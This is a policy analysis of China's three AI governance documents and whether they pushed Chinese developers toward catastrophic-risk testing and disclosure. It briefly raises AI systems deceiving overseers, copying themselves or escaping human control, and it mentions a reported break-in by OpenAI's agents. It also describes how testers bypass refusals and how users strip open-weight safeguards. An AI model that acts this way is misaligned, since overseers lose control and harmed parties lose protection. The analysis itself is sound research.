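# China's Global AI Governance Initiative and Action Plan and their effect on safety testing by Chinese AI developers

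## The question, the institutions and the kinds of testing

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's president, Xi Jinping, announced on 18 October 2023, is a statement of principles for developing and governing artificial intelligence (AI). China later released two more documents at the World AI Conference, a yearly gathering of companies and officials in Shanghai. These were the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, in July 2024, and the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, on 26 July 2025. Together, the three documents set out China's position on AI in international forums. All three call for testing AI according to risk, and none is a law.

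Over the same years Chinese companies began to build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Besides giving false or offensive answers, such models might help someone mount a large cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or might escape human control. The question is whether China's stance abroad led its developers to test for these dangers and disclose the results. It could have, because a government that tells other countries to test AI according to risk invites questions about its own companies, and might press them to have an answer ready. But a government can also take such a position without requiring anything of its own developers.

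### Testing, reporting and disclosing

The question of whether developers test covers three separate outcomes: running catastrophic-risk tests, reporting the results to the state, and disclosing them to the public. A developer must test before it has results to share, but it can then report them, disclose them, do both or neither. For example, a company may check whether its model helps with weapons, then release the model and keep the results private. It may give a regulator documents that nobody else sees. It may also publish a policy on the tests it plans to run before it has run any.

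Outsiders can reliably observe only what developers disclose, so the evidence is skewed toward published results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed releases from nine leading Chinese developers and found no published safety results for the great majority. The companies could still have tested in private, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The low publication count is therefore only weak evidence that they did not test. Reports to the state are even harder to study, since neither the companies nor the state has much reason to discuss them.

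### Content-safety tests and catastrophic-risk tests

Chinese developers must test their models, mostly for content safety, meaning whether a model produces text or images that are illegal, politically forbidden or offensive. Before a company can legally launch a model in China, it must file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and meet the CAC's standards, according to China Media Project's *How China sees AI safety* (2025). Under a standard in force since 1 November 2025, a developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers every language and type of content the service offers, and update it at least monthly. The standard lists 31 risks. Some would be familiar to a foreign tester, but the first ones listed are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity and endangering national security.

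For example, one set of sample questions, which a key body in the drafting of the standard helped to write, treats Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". When China Media Project asked a model from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) about Taiwan's democratisation, the response was that no such process existed. Under the question set, that answer would presumably count as safe.

Catastrophic-risk testing checks whether a model could help cause mass harm or escape human control. For example, a tester might check whether the model can advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. Several Chinese institutes with government links already run such tests, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*. The same institutes also test for output that the government considers harmful to China's national image, and Singer, Elmgren and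 Guest caution that the quality and nature of the work is sometimes unclear. So when an institute announces that it has "evaluated the safety" of a model, readers can't tell from that alone which kind of testing it did.

Tests for content safety and for dangerous capabilities also use different methods. In a content-safety test, a refusal often counts as a pass, because the tester wants to know what an ordinary user will see. In a dangerous-capability test, a refusal reveals little, because the tester needs to know what a determined person could get out of the model. The tester therefore tries to get around the refusal, or uses a version of the model that no longer refuses, and then judges whether the help goes beyond what that person could easily find elsewhere. A model could pass every political question in a content-safety test and still be capable of helping someone carry out a poisoning.

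Some tests belong in neither group. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had started building a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These problems matter to users and businesses but are far less severe than mass harm.

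### One Chinese word for safety and security

Official Chinese texts often leave it unclear which of these tests they mean, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking engineers usually keep apart. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All anquan Is the Same"), borrows a distinction in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm that threats in its surroundings may do to the system. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the new name announced a change of mission that the usual Chinese translation cannot show.

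Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, thinks using the word *anquan* for both hazards and attacks causes practical harm. Engineers might argue that a self-driving car is safe because they have dealt with every hazard they identified, but that argument fails if an attacker installs a tampered software update. If the review papers use *anquan* for both problems, reviewers may check the list of hazards without asking what the engineers did about attackers.

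The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and translators differ on which to use. In February 2024 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued a set of requirements for generative AI. One English translation is titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, call the draft "Basic Security Requirements". On the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), *anquan* is translated as "Safety" in the document's title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

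*Anquan* can also mean the political security of the Communist Party, and this meaning matters most for the tests that companies must pass. Sheehan has argued that the ambiguous phrase "AI safety" in Chinese policy documents has started to cover international concerns, including existential risk. Alex Colville of China Media Project doubts that the Chinese and international meanings match, because China's binding standards put political security first. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since such a broad term can gain a new meaning and keep an old one. The list of risks in a Chinese document is a much better guide to its intent than the word *anquan* in its title.

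### Regulators and developers

As of November 2026, China had no national law devoted to AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), though the state planning agency had just promised to speed up work on one. In the meantime, several bodies share responsibility for governing AI.

The CAC, which began by managing internet content, is the main regulator of online services and generative AI. It runs the filing system that models must go through to enter the Chinese market. TC260 writes the technical standards that companies follow to comply with the CAC's rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

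The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the use of AI in industry and is also involved in standards and ethics review. In August 2026 an MIIT official said China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards (Yan, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, also evaluates models. Companies register for its assessments, and CAICT issues certificates and publicises the results (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). A safety pledge was made in December 2024 through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium of companies that works under MIIT's guidance.

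The CAC, whose tests grew out of content control, can keep a model off the market. CAICT has some experience testing for dangerous capabilities, but its tests are voluntary for companies.

Nine developers account for most of the models at issue. Four are large internet companies: Alibaba (best known for online shopping), Tencent (the messaging app WeChat), Baidu (its search engine) and ByteDance (TikTok). The other five are younger companies that concentrate on AI models: DeepSeek (which grew out of a hedge fund), Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai (the GLM models), MiniMax and StepFun.

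### Why open weights change what a test has to cover

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds. If a model has open weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and modify it. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, traces how open-weight models became prominent as Chinese laboratories hurried to respond to OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), most Chinese laboratories now publish their weights, and by March 2026 other developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

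When a person uses a chatbot on a company's website, the request goes to the company's servers, where one filter can block it before it reaches the model and another can check the answer on the way back. The company can also suspend an account or quickly fix a weakness for every user. A person who downloads the weights gets none of these controls, only the model and whatever refusal behavior its developer trained into it, and further training can weaken that behavior. TC260 acknowledges in its 2026 framework that users can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot fix every copy. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards.

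So a good result for the hosted chatbot may not show that the downloadable model is safe. To learn the risk of publishing weights, a developer has to test the model without the hosted service's filters, and do so before release, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. DeepSeek accepted this reasoning in its risk policy of December 2026, which provides for separate assessments of the hosted service and the weights (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

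Openness also has safety benefits. Outside researchers can test an open model even if its developer did not, and cybersecurity defenders can use it. Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

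### Control and growth since 2017

Chinese AI policy has swung back and forth since 2017, so it is risky to attribute a change in company behaviour to any single document. Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which China's leaders treat technology as a source of economic growth and regulate companies lightly when they feel technologically weak, then reassert control, particularly over ideology, when they feel strong.

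In 2017 China adopted a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its share of global investment in AI start-ups jumped from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, and there were few rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the effort, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had only a marginal role. From 2020, many in the party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States, and the economy, which grew by 8.4% in 2021, seemed strong enough to withstand a crackdown on technology companies. The CAC became the dominant regulator and wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and "AI safety" in those years largely meant controlling content.

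ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed Chinese leaders that they had fallen behind, just as the economy weakened and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. In April 2023 the CAC still proposed that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which no developer could have done. Scholars and companies objected, and the final rules of July 2023 were milder. The government also postponed a planned comprehensive AI law. The 2023 Initiative and the 2024 Declaration both date from this more permissive period, when more senior academics with government connections also began to call for work on catastrophic risks.

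DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, restored the leaders' confidence while the economy stayed weak. Until then, confidence and the economy had moved together. Singer and Sheehan did not claim to know which would prevail, but they noted that companies had enjoyed fairly wide latitude over frontier safety and might now hesitate to depart from norms emerging from the party. Any new testing in 2025 or 2026 could therefore be a result of tightening domestic control that happened to coincide with the Action Plan. The cycle is an interpretation of only four periods, so it is more useful as a warning against simple causal explanations than as a forecast.

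### Main dates

- **18 October 2023:** Xi Jinping announces the Global AI Governance Initiative.
- **November 2023:** Chinese representatives attend the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.
- **February 2024:** TC260 issues its basic requirements for generative AI services.
- **July 2024:** China releases the Shanghai Declaration.
- **September 2024:** TC260 publishes the first AI Safety Governance Framework.
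- **December 2024:** DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies sign the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1.
- **February 2025:** The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions, launches in Paris.
- **26 July 2025:** China releases the Global AI Governance Action Plan.
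- **September 2025:** TC260 publishes version 2.0 of its framework.
- **1 November 2025:** The content-safety standard for generative AI takes effect.
- **July 2026:** The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body, begins life in Shanghai.
- **September 2026:** TC260 publishes version 3.0 of its framework.
- **3 December 2026:** DeepSeek publishes a summary of its risk policy.

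## What the three documents ask AI developers to do

None of the three documents tells companies to test a particular kind of model for a particular danger. China wrote them mainly for other governments and the United Nations, with companies as one audience among many. If the documents put pressure on developers, they did so through officials who read a vague call for testing as a reason to act. The exact wording and the standing of whoever issued it therefore both matter.

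### Who issued the documents, and for whom

Xi announced the 2023 Initiative in a speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued the same day, presents the Initiative as a set of Chinese proposals and a blueprint for international discussion and rule-making.

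Five days later, China's ambassador to the United Nations sent the Initiative to the Secretary-General "for your reference". In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) asked the UN to circulate it under five items of the General Assembly's agenda, one of which was the convention that bans biological weapons. Only this covering letter links the Initiative to biology, one of the main subjects of catastrophic-risk testing, because the Initiative contains nothing about it. China (2025) submitted the Initiative again, this time to a UN commission on science and technology, four months after the Action Plan came out.

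The Initiative has no legal force in China. It sets no penalties and gives no agency new powers, so a company can't violate it in the way it can violate the CAC's rules. The entry *Global AI Governance Initiative* in AGORA, an American database of AI laws and policies, lists the document as "enacted" by the central government and as applying mainly to the private sector. That description may suit the subject matter, but it could give the impression that the Initiative is binding.

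The 2025 Action Plan came out in the name of the World AI Conference, and Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, announced it, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a notice from the American standards institute ANSI. It addresses "all parties", from governments and companies to individual citizens. Liang Zheng, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, wrote in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* (2025), a column for the state news agency Xinhua, that China had released the plan jointly with international partners, though the plan doesn't list any. He also described the existing international consensus on AI governance as fragile and weakly binding, and presented the plan as a step from shared values to shared action. The plan is no more legally binding on governments and companies than the Initiative was.

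### The unnamed "we" of the 2024 Declaration

The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) is written like a communiqué that governments negotiated at a summit, but it has no signatories. In the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's English text, an unnamed "we" agrees, resolves and decides to act together.

Reports from the time differ on whose declaration it was. Concordia AI (2024), a Chinese AI safety organisation, reported that Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, announced it at the opening ceremony. TechNode, a technology news site, also named Chen. China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024), which appeared on the central government's website, credited "the city". A day later, Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) credited China. In *Call for international cooperation in growth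 and governance of AI*, local reporter Zhu (2024) called it a Shanghai declaration that represented China's stance.

In the Declaration, "we" most likely means the hosts of the conference. Besides the Shanghai government, they included the Foreign Ministry, the state planning agency, MIIT and the CAC, according to a commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2024). The Declaration's last paragraph supports this reading. In it, "we" look forward to positive responses from governments, scientists and industry around the world, which suggests that the hosts were not signing on industry's behalf. On this reading, Chinese developers who exhibited at the conference promised nothing through the Declaration.

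Still, the Declaration was more than city publicity, since two of the hosts, MIIT and the CAC, oversee AI companies. Cai Cuihong wrote in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (2024), an article republished by Fudan University, that the Declaration's drafters meant to extend and implement Xi's Initiative. The party's newspaper also described the whole conference as an important step to implement the Initiative, in People's Daily Online's *2024 World AI Conference* (2024). An official who wanted authority for a testing programme would thus have gained more by citing Xi's Initiative than the Shanghai Declaration.

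### 2023: risk levels and human control

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023, English version) calls for a testing and assessment system "based on AI risk levels" in the fifth of its 11 proposals. The Initiative also calls for "agile governance", which means adjusting rules quickly as the technology changes, and for managing AI by category and tier, which means treating riskier systems more strictly.

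The Chinese phrase for the system (风险等级测试评估体系) is literally "risk-level testing and assessment system". It could mean that the risk level determines the testing, as the English wording suggests, or that the system tests AI to find out its risk level. Neither language version makes clear which is intended. Under the first reading, an official could place a homework helper in a low tier because of its purpose and exempt it from demanding tests. Under the second, every model would need some testing before anyone knew its tier. The second approach suits general-purpose models better, since a model advertised for homework help may also be able to help with a cyberattack.

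The next sentence in the Initiative is the only one in the three documents that gives developers a duty connected with catastrophic risk. "R&D entities" should make AI more explainable and predictable, improve their data, ensure that AI always remains under human control, and build AI that others can review, monitor and trace. The wording on control is just as strong in the Chinese original, where developers (研发主体) ensure that AI is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下).

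This is a substantial demand on paper, but it doesn't mention testing. The call for testing is in a separate sentence that doesn't mention developers. "Human control" is also undefined, so a company could argue that its model is under human control because an employee can switch off the server. A safety researcher would want to know whether the model would deceive that employee or copy itself elsewhere first, and only a test could provide evidence on that.

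### 2024: national conditions and self-discipline

The 2024 Declaration encouraged countries, "in light of their national conditions", to make laws and set up a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels. The Initiative had not specified who should build the system, and could have been read as calling for an international one. The Declaration left the job to each state and let each decide what suited it. A foreign government that cited the Declaration to ask why a Chinese model had not been tested for biological-weapons risks could therefore expect to be told that Chinese conditions required other tests.

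In July 2026 China released an action plan on AI ethics under MIIT's guidance. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the plan again asked countries to act in light of their national conditions, this time on matters including tiered risk control.

The Declaration encourages "more timely and agile self-discipline norms" for the industry, based on national laws and testing systems. These are rules that companies adopt voluntarily, without waiting for legislation. The pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed through the AIIA in December 2024 is an example, although the Declaration contains no plan for it.

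The Declaration also says that "we" agree to work with international organisations and professional institutes to share policies and practices of testing, assessment, certification and regulation. This is much weaker than disclosure, since a regulator can explain its test procedures at an international workshop without releasing any results.

### 2025: four points of the Action Plan

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has more on safety than either earlier text, most of it in point 10. That point calls for the world to assess AI risks in good time, build "a risk testing and evaluation system", share information on threats and develop emergency response. It also calls for secure development standards, more research spending, and better interpretability and transparency. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 conference called the safety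 proposals detailed but their implementation unclear.

In Chinese, the 2025 Action Plan calls for testing slightly more strongly than the 2023 Initiative, but gives a weaker indication of how results would affect the treatment of a model. The Initiative proposes to "promote the establishment of" (推动建立) a testing system, while the Action Plan, in the text Xinhua released, proposes to "establish" (建立) one. But the plan proposes only to "explore" (探索) management by category and tier, which the Initiative had listed among the things to carry out. The plan also drops the words "risk level" from the name of the testing system.

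The offer to share threat information may not extend to safety test results. In the Chinese text, "threat information sharing" (威胁信息共享) appears next to a mechanism for emergency response, which suggests that it means warnings about attacks and accidents. A developer could join such an exchange and report a new way of hijacking chatbots without disclosing its own pre-release tests.

Point 12 has greater potential. It lists platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments (安全测评互认平台) among the things that leading AI countries might do. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's assessment. If Indonesia recognised a Chinese laboratory's assessment of a medical chatbot, for example, the seller would save the cost of a second assessment in Indonesia. Unless recognition is a formality, Indonesian officials would want to know what the laboratory tested and how the product performed,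 which would give the developer a commercial reason to produce a usable report.

However, the platforms appear in a list of ways to support developing countries, between joint laboratories and training programmes. Point 12 does not link them to frontier models. It also does not specify what the assessments should cover, so governments could use such a platform to recognise each other's content-safety tests without assessing catastrophic risk.

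Point 13 of the plan encourages AI companies from different countries to talk, learn from each other's applications, and cooperate on ethics and safety "in specific domains and scenarios". These exchanges could help a Chinese developer learn how a foreign competitor tests for dangerous capabilities, but the plan asks the developer only to take part in them.

Under point 9 of the plan, public bodies should regularly assess the safety of the AI they use in services such as healthcare, education and transport. This is the only recurring assessment in the plan. The drafters did not specify one for frontier models or their developers.

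### What a developer would still need to know

A rule on testing normally has to specify who tests, what they test for, when a result counts as dangerous, what becomes public, and who enforces the rule. The table shows what each document specifies on these points. A dash means that the text gives no answer, and words in brackets are the closest it comes to one.

| | 2023 Initiative | 2024 Declaration | 2025 Action Plan |
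|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test? | — | — (countries may set up testing systems) | Public bodies, for AI in public services |
| For which capability? | — | — | — |
| At what threshold? | — (undefined "risk levels") | — (undefined "risk levels") | — (tiers to "explore") |
| With what publication? | — | — (sharing of testing practices) | — (sharing of threat information) |
| Enforced by whom? | — | — (national laws, industry self-discipline) | — |

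Because of these gaps, nobody can check whether a developer complies. Suppose one company runs the CAC's content-safety questions, passes, and publishes nothing. Another spends months with outside biologists measuring how much its model helps a novice handle a pathogen, then publishes the results. Both have acted consistently with all three documents. If Chinese developers began to act more like the second company, the duty to follow these documents could not explain the change, because the first company had already met that duty.

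The documents also can't supply the content of a catastrophic-risk test. Someone who designs a test for biological risk has to choose the tasks, decide how much help from a model is too much, and decide what happens to a model that gives it. Those decisions have to come from other sources, such as foreign developers, Chinese scientists or domestic regulators. At most, the documents can help explain why a Chinese official or company decided that testing was worth doing.

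Such gaps are common in diplomacy because governments that disagree on detail often settle for principles, so the lack of a threshold is not evidence of bad faith. It is more significant that the Action Plan, a text for governments, does not mention frontier risks, since the phrase was in use at the same conference. On the day the plan came out, CAICT and several research institutions released an expanded version of the voluntary industry pledge, with a new commitment on preventing the risks of frontier AI, according to Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025).

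### Terrorists and human control drop out

The dangers described in the documents also changed. The Initiative has a passage on the possible misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and organised criminals, which the Declaration repeats. The Action Plan has no such passage, but point 10 refers to preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI without describing who might do it.

The English translations hide part of the change. In 2023 the translators wrote "misuse and malicious use" for 恶用滥用, which means malicious use (恶用) and abuse (滥用). In 2025 they wrote "misuse and abuse" for 误用、滥用, where 误用 means mistaken use. So "misuse" translates "abuse" in the earlier text and "mistaken use" in the later one, which no longer includes the Chinese word for malicious use. A hospital relying on a chatbot for a diagnosis it can't make would be an example of mistaken use. A group using a model to plan an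 attack fits the 2023 wording much better, though "abuse" is broad enough to cover it in 2025 as well.

The requirement for human control weakened in two steps. The Initiative made developers responsible for keeping AI under human control. The Declaration mentions only "human decision-making and supervision", and applies it only to the use of AI tools to manage AI risks, such as a program that looks for fake videos. The 2025 Action Plan keeps only the terms "controllability" (可控性), which the Initiative had also used, and "safe and controllable" (安全可控), both in its opening paragraphs. These terms describe a property that AI should have, but they don't specify who controls it or make developers responsible for it.

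The Initiative's appeal for caution in military AI disappeared as well; neither later document has one.

China had not necessarily stopped worrying about terrorists or loss of control. In November 2025, after the Action Plan had appeared, it resubmitted the Initiative to the UN with the old wording. The Action Plan may also have favoured clauses on data centres over clauses on extremists because it seeks support from many developing countries. The change matters mainly for judging whether the state's stance abroad led developers to test for catastrophic risks. If that stance had been pushing them steadily harder toward such testing, the later texts would probably be more explicit about catastrophic risks, but they are less explicit about them, even though they cover safety in general in more detail.

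### Equal rights, aid and open source

Testing takes up very little of the three documents. The clause that calls for a testing system is 14 characters long in the Chinese text of both the Initiative and the Action Plan. In the English Action Plan, Liang counted 20 uses of "global", 16 of "international" and one of "testing".

Far more of the text concerns access to AI. In the Initiative, China said that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system. It opposed "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back. It also opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. These objections were fairly clearly aimed at the United States, which was already restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The Declaration has a milder line about avoiding technical barriers. A Xinhua commentary (2024)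 quoted the passage shortly after rejecting the "small yard, high fence", a phrase for the American policy of tightly guarding a few key technologies.

The Action Plan appeared three days after the White House published its own AI plan. Liang emphasized the contrast between the American plan, which included stronger export controls, and the Chinese one, which offered cooperation, infrastructure and shared data. ANSI, the American standards body, also focused mainly on development in its summary of the Chinese Action Plan. It listed the plan's emphases as infrastructure, the use of AI across industries, data, openness, sustainability and international cooperation, but did not list model testing.

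In all three texts, China called for developing countries to have more say in AI governance. In the Initiative and the Action Plan, it also promoted practical help with building up their own AI. China used the Initiative to support talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. However, WAICO, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members, operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). These offers are likely to appeal to governments that want cheap access to capable models. Such governments have less reason to press Chinese developers for dangerous-capability results, particularly if more testing would mean later or more restricted releases.

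Of the documents' requests, those on open source are the most directly relevant to safety testing. The Initiative called for AI technologies to be made publicly available on open-source terms. The Declaration mentions only a general "spirit of openness", but much of point 5 of the Action Plan covers open source, proposing cross-border open-source communities, secure platforms and shared technical documentation. Lu Xiao, a science-policy researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Global Times (2025) that the plan raised open source to an unprecedented height, and that this would bring more developing countries and small companies into AI.

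Yet none of the documents makes testing a condition of publishing a model's weights, which a developer can't undo. The documents encourage developers to publish weights, and a company that does so without checking a powerful model for dangerous capabilities violates no clear requirement in them.

Two parts of Point 5 could be used to justify a stricter rule. It calls for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, and it limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. A regulator could decide that the weights of a model with serious cyberattack capabilities are sensitive, and require testing to identify such models. But the plan doesn't define "sensitive", so a regulator could equally apply the word to trade secrets or military technology and not to model weights.

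### Room for ministries, or no commitment at all

On a favourable reading, the vagueness is useful. Xi's name on the Initiative gives Chinese agencies a reason to work on AI risk, and the lack of detail lets their experts choose the methods and change them as models improve. A text with precise thresholds might have been out of date within a year, or might never have been approved. Some agencies did invoke the Initiative. TC260's first safety framework, of September 2024, opens by stating that its purpose was to implement it, according to the translation in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Three months later, CAICT cited the Initiative in the preface to *人工智能风险治理报告* ("AI Risk Governance Report", 2024).

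A sceptic could still argue that the documents commit nobody. In the Initiative, China asked for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", and the Declaration's reference to national conditions serves the same purpose. An agency could implement the texts by building a demanding testing programme or by relabelling its existing content-safety tests. The citations are also weak evidence of the documents' influence, because a Chinese agency gains by quoting the president whether or not he prompted its work. In its preface, CAICT quoted the Initiative's general language on preventing risk and making AI safe and controllable, but did not mention the testing clause.

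These readings are compatible, because a text can permit action without ordering it. The sceptical one seems closer to the truth for companies, since officials could cite the texts but nothing in them bound developers. Liang, who is sympathetic to the Action Plan, described its spirit in much the same way to Global Times. He said that the governance China has in mind means promoting development and safeguarding safety, not regulation.

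Liang also cited China's rules on generative AI services and on labelling AI-made content as examples of Chinese governance that the world was learning from. The final rules on generative AI services date from July 2023, three months before Xi announced the Initiative, so China was already regulating the industry when it began to recommend risk-based testing to others. This complicates any claim that the documents influenced domestic practice. They may partly describe, for foreign readers, a system that Chinese developers would have faced anyway.

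## How the wish to be heard abroad built safety bodies in China

The three documents gave developers little to follow, but China's wish to take part in international talks on AI safety may have affected developers indirectly. A government that joins such talks has to send people who can discuss how to tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and few diplomats can. It may therefore turn to scientists and policy scholars, and give them a title or an institution so that foreign officials know whom to contact. Those experts might then use their new standing at home to urge the ministries that could require testing to do so.

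China lacked such people at its first official AI talks with the United States, in Geneva in May 2024. It sent the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, and neither side brought enough technical expertise, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from mid-2026. The ministry can't assess a frontier model's risks itself and depends heavily on outside experts, including scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It also lacks the rank and budget to direct the agencies that govern AI in China. So even if the ministry wanted developers to test more, someone else would have to persuade the regulators.

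### Bletchley Park and the first safety institutes

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest account of how Chinese experts got their own institution. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. Interviews are probably the best way to learn about a process that happened mostly out of public view, though people who help build an institution may overrate their own part in it.

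Their account centres on the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, two weeks after Xi announced the 2023 Initiative. Britain had invited China despite considerable controversy, and China signed the summit's declaration along with the United States, the European Union and others. The signatories recognised that the most capable frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a more specific statement about frontier models than any in the Initiative.

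At the same summit, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies for reducing the risks of advanced AI. The British institute planned to test, for example, whether a language model made it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. Leading Chinese experts saw a chance of more formal cooperation and increasingly wanted a Chinese institute that could take part.

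In this account, the motive came from the Bletchley summit and the foreign institutes. The Initiative came out before either institute existed, and Singer and colleagues treat it mainly as background. The evidence that taking part in safety talks had an effect is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the Initiative's text did.

### The scholars and the former diplomat

Singer and colleagues call the people who pushed for the institute "policy entrepreneurs", who promote an idea for years and use political opportunities as they arise. Three of the most important are at Tsinghua University. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi has praised his work in a public letter. Xue Lan leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of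 foreign affairs, leads a Tsinghua centre that has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks.

At the 2024 World AI Conference, where China released the Shanghai Declaration, Yao said of AI's danger to humanity that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In an article they co-wrote in the journal *Science* that May, he and Xue had also warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

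These experts were working on the subject well before the Initiative. In 2019 Fu led the drafting of AI principles that included safety and controllability. In 2021 an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms that called for AI to always remain under human control. The Initiative made the same demand of developers two years later. The strongest safety demand in China's foreign position therefore had a domestic precedent, though the similar wording doesn't prove that the Initiative's drafters copied the norms. The experts probably shaped what China said abroad and then gained standing at home from their international role.

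The idea of a Chinese institute became public in June 2024 at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre, where several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically after the American safety advocate Max Tegmark raised the subject. The following month, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The decision listed this goal alongside public-safety problems such as pandemics but did not specify which AI risks it meant. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. Even so, many observers expected an institute that would test frontier models, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

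Several groups then seemed to compete for the role. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites whose operators claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and presented a similar network at the UN in September. He went on to lead the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which serves the city and appears to evaluate Chinese models.

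This competition is some of the best evidence that a role abroad could create testing capacity at home, since at least one of the apparent contenders seems to have started safety testing. The evidence is only suggestive, because Beijing is a centre of AI research and its city government might have wanted a safety institute anyway.

### The launch in Paris

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its founders were Tsinghua, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two bodies under MIIT: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The inclusion of the last surprised Singer and colleagues, who found it had little connection to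 AI and suggested it might represent industry's interests.

CnAISDA is a network of these institutions, and the safety institutes of France, India and Canada are also networks. With a network, the Chinese government did not have to choose one of the competing groups. Fu described CnAISDA as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes and said it had government support, though Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government supported it.

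By June 2025 CnAISDA did not appear to have any staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute had over 100 staff and started with £50 million a year. CnAISDA's listed address was at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues concluded that its main function was to represent China in international discussions. They thought the government backed it mostly to take part in those discussions, and less out of concern about catastrophic risk.

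However, the statement that CnAISDA presented in Paris was more explicit about catastrophic risk than any of China's three documents. It called for the means to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating. The English version also called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version has only "early warning" (预警). The difference matters for testing because someone has to measure whether a system has reached a threshold.

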